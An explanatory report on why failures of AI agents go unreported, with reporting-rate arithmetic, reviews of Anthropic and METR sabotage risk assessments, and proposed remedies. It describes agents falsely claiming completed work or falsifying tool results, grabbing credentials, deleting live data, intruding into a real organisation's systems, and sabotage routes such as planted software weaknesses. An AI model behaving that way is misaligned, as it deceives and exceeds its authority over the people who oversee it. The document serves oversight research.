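*Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), a report by the inspector general of the US health department, examined whether hospitals' own reporting systems contained the harm that reviewers had identified among Medicare patients discharged in October 2008. The systems contained an estimated 14% of the events. Staff had not regarded 62% of all the events as reportable, and another 25% were of a kind that staff usually reported but had not reported this time.

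The hospital figure corresponds to escalation within a company. In the invented chain, 90 of 1,000 failures (9%) are escalated, compared with the hospitals' 14%. The 62% is probably the most relevant number for agents. Hospital staff mostly failed to report events because they didn't think the events qualified, and the freight company's team was likewise unsure on Wednesday whether a restored table was an incident.

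Some differences suggest that agent failures would go unreported more often than drug reactions. A doctor who suspects a reaction knows which public body to tell and has a form to fill in, and many countries require at least drug manufacturers to pass on the reports they receive. An engineer who sees an agent fail has a support desk run by a supplier instead. A drug also stays the same for decades, while a model may be replaced within months, so a late report can arrive after the developer has withdrawn the model.

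Other differences point the opposite way. A rash may come from the drug, the illness or something the patient ate, but when a database table is missing, the loss is obvious and a good log can show which command removed it. A single report about software can also be more useful than one about a drug, because a developer can rerun the task many times, which a doctor can't do with a patient.

The 94% figure should not be taken as the rate for agents, but the method of measurement carries over better. Medical researchers could calculate a rate because the charts existed and they were given access to them. Under ZDR the equivalent records belong to customers, so a developer would need their consent. It could ask several hundred customers to let an independent auditor go through their restored backups, database logs and support tickets, count the agent failures, and check how many of them the developer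 had heard about.

The study would have to be fairly large. If auditors found 500 failures and the developer had received reports of 10, the reporting rate would be 2%, with a 95% interval from about 1.1% to 3.6%. If they found only 50 failures and the true rate was also 2%, there would be a 36% chance that the developer had heard of none of them. Even a large audit would probably overestimate the reporting rate, because companies that agree to one are likely to be more open than average and because auditors would miss failures that left no trace in the records.

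## What can be concluded from a lack of reports?

Nobody has published such an audit, but developers and evaluators still have to interpret a lack of reports. A month without complaints about deleted tables could mean that agents deleted none, or that customers restored their tables without reporting the deletions. Assessments of Claude Opus 4.6, the model in the PocketOS case, show that experts do count a lack of reports in a model's favour.

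### Quiet as evidence of safety

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* rated the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 as "very low but not negligible". Sabotage here means actions a model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. METR agreed with the rating, but wrote in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* that it would be less confident if the model had not already spent weeks in public use "without major incidents or dramatic new capability demonstrations".

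Companies often want people to know when they get a model to do something astonishing, but they have many reasons to keep quiet when an agent fails. A lack of reported demonstrations is therefore better evidence that none happened than a lack of reported incidents is.

Some failures also take more than a few weeks to surface. For example, an agent might set up an invoice rule incorrectly at a company whose accountants check the rules once a quarter. Three weeks after a model's release, errors made at random times since the release would be ten and a half days old on average. With 91 days between checks, the accountants would have found only about 12% of them.

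Anthropic's argument about Opus 4.6 relied on experience with the previous model, Opus 4.5. According to the February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), customers had used Opus 4.5 so widely, including for high-stakes work, that warning signs would probably have appeared if it had been consistently pursuing misaligned goals (goals its developer did not intend). Anthropic had seen no such signs, and it considered Opus 4.6 similar enough for the same reasoning to apply.

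Anthropic says that this argument doesn't work for every future model. It requires a similar earlier model that was not dramatically less capable, and "significant visibility into its use". The second condition is hard to meet for agents in companies. Anthropic says in the same report that it knows less about how outsiders use its models than about how its own staff do, and it sees even less under zero data retention.

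METR doubted that Opus 4.5 was similar enough to Opus 4.6 for its behaviour to give strong assurance about the newer model. It also pointed out that Anthropic had never specified how much misaligned behaviour, or what kind, would count against its conclusion. Without such a threshold, it is hard to say how many customer reports would have changed Anthropic's mind.

Anthropic has not always used this kind of evidence. Its pilot risk report (2025) left out most of what it had learned from Opus 4 after release, so that the analysis could also cover later models. The August edition of the *Risk Report* (2026) again argues from experience with earlier models. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic still raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

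Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, gave METR's view of that estimate in October. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but more because the models' abilities were limited than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic kept out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

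If an assessment would probably miss a high risk, finding nothing is weak evidence that the risk is low. The same applies to a lack of customer reports, and in that case the strength of the evidence can be calculated.

### The arithmetic of zero reports

Let *p* be the probability that a run, meaning one task given to an agent, ends in a failure, and let *n* be the number of runs. If the runs are independent, the probability of no failures at all is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%. Solving for it gives

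*p* ≈ −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3 / *n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 10,000 runs without a failure, the upper bound is 0.03%, or three failures in 10,000 runs.

That calculation assumes that the developer would hear about every failure. If *r* is the reporting rate, each run produces a report with probability *p* × *r*, so the bound after *n* runs without a report is

*p* ≈ 3 / (*n* × *r*)

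| Reporting rate | Upper bound on the failure rate after 10,000 runs and no reports | Failures at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.03% | 3 |
| 50% | 0.06% | 6 |
| 10% | 0.3% | 30 |
| 2% | 1.5% | 150 |

At a reporting rate of 2%, a developer whose agents failed 150 times would expect three reports, but would still have a 5% chance of receiving none. A developer who receives no reports can therefore conclude with about 95% confidence that there were no more than 150 failures, though there may have been none.

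A developer can make up for a low reporting rate with more runs. At a rate of 2%, it would need 500,000 runs without a report to get back to a bound of 0.03%, and a large developer's customers may well complete that many. But more runs don't help with failures that no customer notices, because *r* is zero for those failures and a lack of reports sets no bound on how often they happen. More runs also don't help much if they come from a hospital that never reports anything, since it would be silent whether or not the agent failed.

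The developer would also have to know the reporting rate, *r*. If an audit estimated *r* at between 1.1% and 3.6%, the bound after 10,000 runs would range from 0.8% to 2.7%.

### Fifty failures or five

Suppose a developer has received no reports and wants to know whether its agents caused 50 failures last month or five. If customers report each failure independently with probability *r*, the chance of receiving no reports is (1 − *r*)^50 if there were 50 failures and (1 − *r*)^5 if there were five.

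| Reporting rate | Chance of silence after 50 failures | Chance of silence after 5 failures | How strongly silence favours 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 36% | 90% | 2.5 to 1 |
| 10% | 0.5% | 59% | 115 to 1 |
| 50% | Less than one in a trillion | 3% | About 35 trillion to 1 |

If customers report 2% of failures, a lack of reports is weak evidence that failures are few. A developer that initially thought five and 50 failures equally likely should now put the chance of five at 71%. If it initially had good reason to think 50 failures four times as likely as five, it should still think 50 more likely, by about 1.6 to 1.

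If each failure has a 50% chance of being reported, five failures would produce no reports only 3% of the time. Silence therefore looks like nearly conclusive evidence that few failures occurred, but a developer that hears nothing should also question whether its reporting channel works.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the channel is broken and blocks every report, and a 90% chance that it works and each failure has a 50% chance of being reported. The chance of receiving no reports is then 10% after 50 failures and 12.8% after five (10% from a broken channel, plus 90% of 3.1%). Silence is only 1.28 times as likely after five failures as after 50, so even this modest doubt about the channel removes nearly all of the evidence that silence would otherwise provide for the lower number.

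A lack of reports may mean that the reporting channel is broken. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, those filters were off for eleven months. This lapse in Anthropic's safeguards didn't involve a customer's agent, but it illustrates the problem, since a lack of alerts can mean either that a filter is off or that it has nothing to catch. Likewise, if Anthropic's software disables the /feedback command for ZDR customers, a lack of feedback from them isn't evidence of how well their agents work.

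A developer can check its reporting channel more easily than it can measure the reporting rate. It could ask a few cooperative customers to file test reports through the usual support desk, account manager or tool maker, then count how many reach the engineers who work on the model. This would test only whether filed reports reach those engineers, not how often customers notice failures or decide to report them.

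### Which failures arrive

The calculations so far use one reporting rate for every failure, but customers report sudden failures, such as a deleted database, much more often than quiet ones, such as a discount rule that undercharges some buyers. A false claim of completed work is even harder to notice because it gives the user a reason to stop checking. Before releasing Opus 4.6, Anthropic found that the model sometimes falsified the results of tools that had failed or returned something unexpected. Users who might have reported an error message have no reason to report an invented success until something else breaks.

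An example with invented numbers shows how this could distort a developer's priorities:

| | Deleted data | False claims of completed work |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 100 | 5,000 |
| Reporting rate | 20% | 0.2% |
| Reports received | 20 | 10 |
| Average cost to the customer | $20,000 | $1,000 |
| Cost in the reported cases | $400,000 | $10,000 |
| Cost in all cases | $2 million | $5 million |

Judging by the reports it receives, the developer would think that deletions did 40 times as much damage as false claims, when false claims actually did two and a half times as much as deletions. It would probably assign its engineers to deletions, which would be useful but would leave the larger problem with little attention.

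The developer could correct for this by dividing the number of reports of each type of failure by that type's reporting rate, but developers have no measured rates for any type. Ten reports would imply 5,000 failures if the rate were 0.2%, and 10,000 if it were 0.1%.

The distortion gets worse if a developer treats fewer complaints as a sign of improvement. An agent that stops and admits it can't finish a task annoys its user, while one that hides a failed test may get a friendly rating. If the developer trains its next model on those ratings, that model's failures may be harder to notice, and complaints would then fall even if failures increased.

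Comparing models by the number of reports has the same weakness. For example, an old model might fail in 200 of 10,000 runs, usually with an obvious error, and customers might report 10% of those failures. Its replacement might fail in 300 of 10,000 runs, but its failures look like finished work, so customers report only 2% of them. The developer would receive 20 reports about the old model and six about the new one. The new model would appear more than three times as reliable, even though it fails 50% more often.

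Differences in data retention can make a newer model look less reliable than an older one. If the developer keeps records from the newer model for 30 days but the older one runs under zero data retention (ZDR), the developer can investigate complaints about the newer model more fully and may confirm more of its failures. A fair comparison would require giving both models the same tasks and checking the results, instead of waiting for complaints.

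Developers can also find a tendency before any customer complains. During internal trials of Opus 4.6, Anthropic saw what it called "aggressive acquisition of authentication tokens". The PocketOS deletion in April involved a token that the agent had found. A lack of customer complaints about such behaviour between the trials and the deletion would not have shown that the tendency had gone away.

### Would a catastrophe stay quiet?

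Defenders of METR's reasoning can reply that it concerns catastrophes, not ordinary failures such as deleted database tables. If an agent shut down a regional power grid, hospitals and newspapers would notice within minutes, even if the operator said nothing. The reporting rate for such events must be close to 100%, so a lack of reports is evidence that none has happened, even if customers hide nearly all their ordinary failures.

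A developer would learn of a sudden, visible disaster without a report from the customer, because everyone would know about it. But investigators might take much longer to establish that an agent was involved. In the Kiro case, the public learned of the agent's alleged role about two months after the outage.

Even perfect reporting gives limited reassurance about very rare events. If ten million runs pass without a catastrophe, the rule of three gives an upper bound of three catastrophes per ten million runs. A model at that bound would cause three on average in the next ten million runs. The calculation also assumes that the next model behaves like the last one. Anthropic lists the possibility that capabilities and tendencies change suddenly as models grow among the limitations of its August assessment.

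Some very large losses would build up gradually from small errors across many companies. If agents made a million billing errors that cost $2,000 each, the total would be $2 billion, as much as in the earlier logistics group example. No single company would see anything remarkable, and few would think their own error worth reporting.

A lack of reports is harder to interpret when the damaging act comes long before the damage. Anthropic's definition of sabotage covers acts that make a later catastrophe more likely. The routes it considers include a model writing a hidden weakness into software, poisoning training data for future models, and deliberately doing poor safety research. Any of these could happen while nobody has anything to report. The eventual catastrophe would be impossible to hide, but until then people could wrongly take the lack of reports to mean that nothing had happened.

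Anthropic acknowledges that a misaligned model could in principle do nothing harmful, or act only in ways that go unnoticed for many months, so a good record would not be sufficient evidence of alignment. It considers such a model very unlikely at current capability levels, because it would expect less careful models to fail visibly first. This argument depends on people noticing and reporting small warning signs as well as disasters.

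How strongly a lack of reports counts against a model having a bad tendency depends on how often that tendency would produce warning signs. Suppose customers complete ten million runs and report only one warning sign in a thousand. If a model with a persistent bad tendency showed a sign in one run out of every thousand, there would be about 10,000 signs and ten reports. The chance of receiving no reports would be less than one in 20,000, so silence would be strong evidence against such a tendency, despite the low reporting rate.

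A model that misbehaves only in one unusual situation might do so in 50 of the ten million runs. At the same reporting rate, the developer would have a 95% chance of receiving no reports. Anthropic similarly distinguishes misaligned goals that a model pursues consistently from "context-dependent" misalignment, which appears only in some situations, and accepts that its case against the second is weaker.

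An incident in Anthropic's own testing shows how a warning sign can go unnoticed. In January 2026, an early version of Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems, one of four intrusions that Anthropic found in its transcripts, according to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Anthropic did not find out until August, after it and METR had judged the model's sabotage risk in February and March.

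This is consistent with METR's statement, which referred to public use and to major incidents. The intrusion happened during a test, the model had been told that it was in a simulation, and the damage was far from catastrophic. But an evaluator would want to know about an intrusion into a real company's systems before treating a few weeks without reported incidents as reassuring.

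## What would make customers report more?

A developer could conclude more from a lack of reports if its customers reported a larger share of failures. Several remedies might raise that share by changing who receives reports, what they contain, what customers gain or risk by sending them, or whether reporting is mandatory. But reporting takes effort, and customers can fix some failures themselves.

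### When the customer's own correction is enough

A read-only password would protect the freight company whichever model its agent used, and it could be in place long before the developer could train a new model. Software can make some corrections automatically. *AIR* (2026) describes a system that detects an agent's incident, contains the damage, restores the environment and writes a rule to prevent a repeat. Its designers tested it on a coding agent, an agent that operates a computer, and an "embodied" agent, which controls something like a robot. They judged the results by hand and found the response robust for the coding agent. Some incidents were irreversible, so the system could not restore the environment.

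For a badly chosen permission, local correction is probably all that anyone needs, and many failures are of that kind. It works less well when the fault is in the model, because each customer may have to suffer the failure before correcting it. Suppose 1,000 customers use a model, and the developer needs ten reports to recognise a fault and fix it. If *r* is the reporting rate, the number of failures before the fix is about

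10 / *r*

Customers suffer about 500 failures first when the reporting rate is 2%, and about 50 when it is 20%. If nobody reports, there could be 1,000 failures, even if every customer prevents a second failure of its own.

American airlines once each corrected their own safety problems. On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control on the way into Dulles airport, near Washington, and descended too early. The plane hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. According to NASA (2021), a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the same mountain. The crew told United, which warned its own pilots, but the airlines had no system for warning each other.

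### Confidential reporting to a neutral body

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a voluntary reporting programme in 1975 and ran it alone for about a year, with little result. Pilots had good reason to be wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences. The FAA then asked NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, to receive the reports. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which the FAA funds and NASA runs, opened in April 1976.

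NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes how a report moves through the system:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or anyone else files a form. Airlines can also forward copies of their internal reports.
2. Two analysts screen it within five working days. They send reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names intact.
3. An analyst may phone the reporter to clarify details.
4. NASA returns the strip of the form that carries the reporter's name, stamped as proof of filing, and keeps no copy. It removes other identifying details and destroys the original.
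5. Selected reports go into a public database. If a report describes a hazard, NASA alerts an organisation that can correct it, but cannot order a correction.

One alert in 2023 concerned confusing taxiway markings in Los Angeles. The airport promised to enlarge a painted X and move it so that pilots would not mistake closed pavement for a taxiway.

The FAA gives limited protection to pilots who file reports. Under its *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), it does not use the reports for enforcement unless they involve a crime or an accident. If it learns of a violation some other way, it can still record the violation, but it waives the fine or suspension if the pilot filed a report within ten days and had no other violation in the previous five years. The violation must also have been inadvertent and not have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.

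NASA's aviation safety reporting system received about 400 reports a month at first. It now usually receives more than 10,000 a month and has received over 2.3 million in total, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). NASA has issued more than 8,150 alerts, or roughly one for every 280 reports. About 42% of reports involve no broken rule, according to the pilots' association AOPA, so protection from penalties cannot be the only motive for reporting. NASA lists rules and equipment that the reports helped bring about, but concedes that nobody can know how many accidents they prevented.

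A similar body for AI agents would mainly help at two of the points where news of a failure gets lost: when staff decide whether to escalate it and when the company decides whether to tell anyone outside. It would not help with failures that nobody notices.

The FAA can also promise pilots leniency because it is the body they fear. A neutral body for agents could not do the same. The freight company fears its clients, its insurer and perhaps a data protection authority, and no single organisation can promise leniency on behalf of them all. The engineer fears the company. A pilot can also write a report from memory, whereas the engineer's best evidence belongs to the employer and contains clients' details.

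### What happened on the railways

American railways have a version closer to the freight company's situation, because the employer has to join. Under the Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS), NASA removes identities from employees' reports and passes the reports to a review team at the railway, which looks for causes and proposes corrections. According to NASA's website for the system, each railway's agreement sets out when an employee who reports escapes discipline. A company that runs agents could promise its engineers the same protection, even if nobody could protect the company itself.

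The evidence on whether confidential reporting improves safety is mixed. Reilly (2017), in a presentation for the railway regulator, reported 16% fewer derailments after five years, or about 7.7 fewer a year. Multer, Safar and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Processes, Outcomes, and Sustainability for FRA's Confidential Close Call Reporting System*, found lower accident rates at participating railways in some cases, but not consistently over time, and could not rule out other causes. Many reports lacked detail, and only 50–60% of employees responded when NASA phoned to ask for more, perhaps because they did not recognise the number.

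Trust also takes time to build. At one large freight railway that tried the system for a year, employees doubted that their reports would stay confidential or that they would escape discipline, according to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Formative Evaluation of a Class I Railroad C3RS Pilot Demonstration* (2026). The railway had previously started other safety initiatives and dropped them after a year. Its three review teams also worked separately. One team corrected outdated terminology at its own terminal but did not recommend a wider correction, even though it agreed that other terminals probably had the same problem. Tool makers can make the same mistake if they add a confirmation prompt to their own product and never tell the developer.

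### Existing bodies for AI

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, launched an AI Incident Sharing initiative in October 2024 with more than 15 companies. It covers "attacks or accidents" (MITRE, 2024), so an agent's mistake could qualify. Companies submit incidents in exchange for access to anonymised data from others, according to IT Brew's *MITRE debuts AI incident sharing initiative* (2024). This should discourage companies from leaving the reporting to other customers, because a company that contributes nothing does not get the data.

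The initiative comes from cybersecurity, and its records are based on STIX, a standard for exchanging information about cyber threats (MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, *Threat-Informed Defense to Secure AI*, 2024). The records cover the affected system and its users, how someone detected the incident, and the attacker, but the freight company's deletion had no attacker. In its plan for 2025, *Secure AI v2* (2025), the centre promised faster sharing of information about both attacks and failures. Even so, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting near misses in AI in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (July 2026).

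Other groups share information about different problems. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, covers vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, according to its slides in NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). The Bank of England's *Frontier AI Information Sharing Forum (FAISF)* brings together large financial institutions to discuss using AI for cyber defence.

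The Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, whose members include the security chiefs of the largest American banks, may be a better candidate to collect reports. It helped Anthropic design Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the monitoring system that lets customers keep their own logs. Its members run similar agents under similar rules, so they could compare failures without telling outsiders which bank had them. But Anthropic describes the centre's role as helping with the design, not collecting reports.

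A national database where companies could report incidents might also increase reporting. The Future Society, a non-profit, has called for one, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025). Experience with ASRS suggests keeping the database separate from any agency that punishes companies.

The main objection to a neutral body is that anonymous reports are hard to investigate. Once NASA returns the name strip, it can no longer ask the pilot anything. A developer would want to ask the customer about permissions and settings, perhaps several times. The body could keep the customer's contact details for a few months and relay questions, although customers would then have to trust it for longer.

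### What a useful report contains

Ezell and colleagues divide the causes of agent incidents into three groups. System factors come from how the developer and tool maker built the agent. Contextual factors come from the task, tools and information in a particular deployment. Cognitive errors are flaws in what the agent observes, understands, decides or does, though the term does not imply that the agent thinks like a person. The deleted table probably involved all three: an agent with no confirmation prompt, a settings file with an unlabelled live address, and a conclusion based on a search of only one repository.

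Testing these explanations takes evidence from several companies. Under zero data retention (ZDR), it would typically be in these places:

| What an investigator needs | Who can supply it under ZDR |
|---|---|
| Prompts, tool results and the agent's responses | The customer or tool maker, if its software stored them |
| The model's reasoning | Possibly nobody, if the customer never received it in full |
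| Exact model version and settings | The customer or tool maker |
| Standing instructions and the code around the model | The tool maker |
| Permissions, credentials, errors, and the state of the database before and after | The customer |
| Training methods and a log of changes to the model | The developer |

Ezell and colleagues suggest putting redacted logs in the report and keeping fuller logs for investigators who ask. They note that OpenAI's users can include a conversation ID when they report a problem so that the company can find the record, but under zero data retention (ZDR) there would be no stored text to find.

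The freight company could send the following without naming a client or a table. The details of the rerun are invented.

| Field | Redacted report |
|---|---|
| System | Product version, model version and settings; ZDR in use |
| Time | Deletion on Tuesday, exact time known; discovered on Wednesday |
| Task | Remove unused tables from a test database |
| Action | Dropped one table from the live database, using an engineer's credentials |
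| What the agent could see | A database address not marked as live; no mention of the table in the one repository it searched |
| Safeguards | Write access allowed; no confirmation prompt |
| Agent's final message | Unused tables removed, all tests pass |
| Harm | Billing job failed; table restored from backup; one day's entries retyped |
| Rerun | With invented data, the agent dropped the table in 3 of 20 runs |
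| Withheld | Names, clients' details and full transcript, which the company will keep for 60 days |

The rerun is the most useful line for the developer. Three deletions in 20 runs suggest a rate of 15%, with a 95% interval from about 3% to 38%. This estimate is imprecise, but it rules out a rate as low as one in ten thousand runs, at least in this setup. The developer can also repeat the test without seeing any of the company's data.

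Few engineers would fill in all of this for a table they had already restored. A shorter first report would help. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the European Commission's form for serious incidents initially requires only a description of what went wrong and the likely cause, with the definitive root cause left for a later report. A developer could do the same and request a rerun only when a case looks new. Customers might never answer the follow-up, as often happens on the railways. Agent software could reduce that risk by filling in the versions, settings and permissions automatically and saving the logs as soon as someone opens a report.

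### Contracts, credits and insurance

A notice clause could require the customer to report any agent action that deleted or changed live data outside the agent's task, and require a tool maker to pass the report to the developer within ten days. This would help where companies keep failures to themselves or tool makers close the ticket without telling the developer. The developer cannot enforce the clause, because it cannot see the failure, but the clause would still give the customer's staff a clear instruction and make it clear to tool makers that forwarding complaints is their job.

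The same contract could protect the customer if the developer promised not to use the report against the customer in a dispute, not to train on it without permission, and to delete it after a fixed period. These promises would not stop the freight company's own client from demanding the report in court. But the promise to delete would solve a problem for customers with ZDR, who may now have to accept years of storage to report a fault.

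Developers can also increase the benefit of reporting by offering credits. In the earlier example, a guaranteed credit of $2,000 was enough to make the freight company report. Customers might send trivial or invented failures to earn credits, so a developer could pay only for failures that it can reproduce and has not seen before, much as it pays for security flaws. Even if a customer staged such a failure in a test database, the developer would still learn something real about the model. But developers should exclude paid reports from any estimate of how often failures happen, because customers would be looking for failures.

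An insurer could require a company to report an agent's mistake to the developer before it pays a claim for that mistake. This would work best for large losses. If the freight company's policy covered only losses above $25,000, the company would not file a claim for a morning's work, so the requirement would never apply. Insurers could instead charge lower premiums to companies that keep agent logs and have a reporting procedure. These measures would also make it easier to trace damage to an agent. Companies would still fear that reporting a mistake could raise their premiums.

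### Counts without content

The classifier results that Anthropic keeps and the alert categories that OpenAI receives already work without the underlying text. Counting agent failures in the same way would require several additions:

- **Categories for agent failures**, such as continuing after an instruction to stop, or claiming that tests passed when the log shows otherwise.
- **Evidence of what happened afterwards.** When someone restores a table, the customer's software could check whether an agent had dropped it and ask the engineer whether that was intended.
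- **The number of runs**, by model version, so that a busy month does not look like a bad one.
- **Confirmation by the customer's staff**, at least for a sample of the alerts.

This is the only remedy here that could make failures substantially easier to notice and trace. The freight company's deletion contained no suspicious text, but the restored backup would have revealed it.

Without confirmation, the alert counts could be badly misleading. Suppose agents complete a million runs and 1,000 of them fail. A detector catches 80% of the failures and wrongly flags 1% of the successful runs. It produces 800 correct alerts and 9,990 false ones, so only about 7% of the alerts are real. If the number of failures doubled, total alerts would rise by only about 7%, from 10,790 to 11,580, and a developer watching the total could easily miss the change.

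Even a bare count may be sensitive. A bank might not want any supplier to know that its agents failed 40 times in a month. One solution is a survey technique that statisticians call randomised response. Each customer's software would toss a virtual coin. On heads, it would truthfully answer whether the customer had a confirmed failure that month. On tails, it would toss again and answer "yes" or "no" at random. Nobody could tell whether a particular "yes" was true, but if π is the true share of customers with a failure, the expected share of "yes" answers is

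*P*(yes) = 0.5π + 0.25

If 300 of 1,000 customers answer "yes", the estimate of π is (0.30 − 0.25) / 0.5, or 10%, with a 95% interval from about 4% to 16%. The method suits common failures and large numbers of customers, but it would be nearly useless for a failure that affects one customer in a thousand.

Tetali argues that privacy technology can help providers investigate failures as well as prevent misuse. But counts alone could only start an investigation, because customers would still have to supply examples. Automated detection would also miss some failures. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents.

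### Compulsory reporting

Data breach notifications in Australia rose sharply after reporting became compulsory. Since 2018, businesses and federal agencies covered by the Privacy Act have had to tell the privacy regulator, the OAIC, about breaches likely to cause serious harm. The OAIC received 964 notifications between April 2018 and March 2019, an increase of 712%, according to Maddocks' *OAIC releases Notifiable Data Breaches Scheme 12-month insights report*. That implies about 119 in the earlier period, when reporting was voluntary. Growth has since been much slower, with 1,112 notifications in 2024 and 1,205 in 2025, according to the OAIC's *Data breach notifications increase to all time high in 2025*.

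The duty to report probably made companies report more, because an eightfold jump in one year is hard to explain by a rise in breaches alone. The figures do not show what share of breaches companies now report. They also cover only reports to a regulator, and a duty to tell an AI supplier might work less well if nobody checked compliance.

Even with a legal duty to report, companies can only report the failures they know about. In the earlier example of 1,000 failures, only 90 reached someone who could decide whether to report them, and customers sent the developer 18 reports. An eightfold increase like Australia's would mean more than 140 reports, which would be possible only if staff also noticed, traced and escalated more failures. A legal duty might encourage them to do so, because companies would need internal procedures to comply.

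The Frontier Model Forum warns that overly broad reporting duties can discourage companies from voluntarily sharing early warnings. If an informal message about a near miss could start a legal deadline, lawyers would want to approve it first. The Forum represents developers, who would have to comply with many such duties, but its concern is reasonable. Sidhu and colleagues describe a broader approach, favored by others, that would make every incident and near miss reportable because harms that look minor individually can add up.

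Aviation has both mandatory and confidential reporting. Filing a confidential report with NASA does not excuse anyone from reports that other rules require, and the promise of confidentiality does not cover accidents. A similar system for AI agents could require customers to report serious harm to their supplier, while near misses and small losses would go to a neutral body. Reports to that body would not count as legal notice.

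### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Noticing failures | Willingness to report | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral body | Little effect, though its alerts tell others what to look for | Higher, once people trust it | Good if it removes identities; small groups are easier to recognise |
| Short, redacted report | Little effect | Higher, because it saves time | Good; the transcript stays with the customer |
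| Notice clause with protection from blame | Little direct effect | Probably higher, though clients can still sue | Depends on the limits on storage and use |
| Credit for a report | Some effect, because customers look harder | Higher for the company, less so for the engineer | No direct effect; may tempt customers to send too much |
| Insurance condition | Some effect if insurers require logs | Higher for large losses only | Another company may see the details |
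| Counts from customers' logs | Large effect for failures that leave a trace | Less need for staff to decide each time | Good for large groups; small counts can identify a customer |
| Legal duty | Some effect through better procedures | Much higher for clear, serious cases | Depends on what the report must contain |

The remedies may work better together than alone. In the earlier example, the freight company stood to gain $500 from reporting and lose $2,100, of which $1,200 was staff time. A form that took two hours instead of twelve would cut the loss to $1,100, and a neutral body that reduced the legal, reputational and confidentiality costs by 80% would cut the loss to $1,380. Either change alone would leave the loss above the gain, but both together would reduce the loss to $380. An anonymous company could not collect a service credit, so its gain would fall to $400, but that would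 still exceed the loss by $20, and the company would report. If leaving out the transcript halved the chance that the developer fixed the fault, the gain would fall to $200 and the company would not report.
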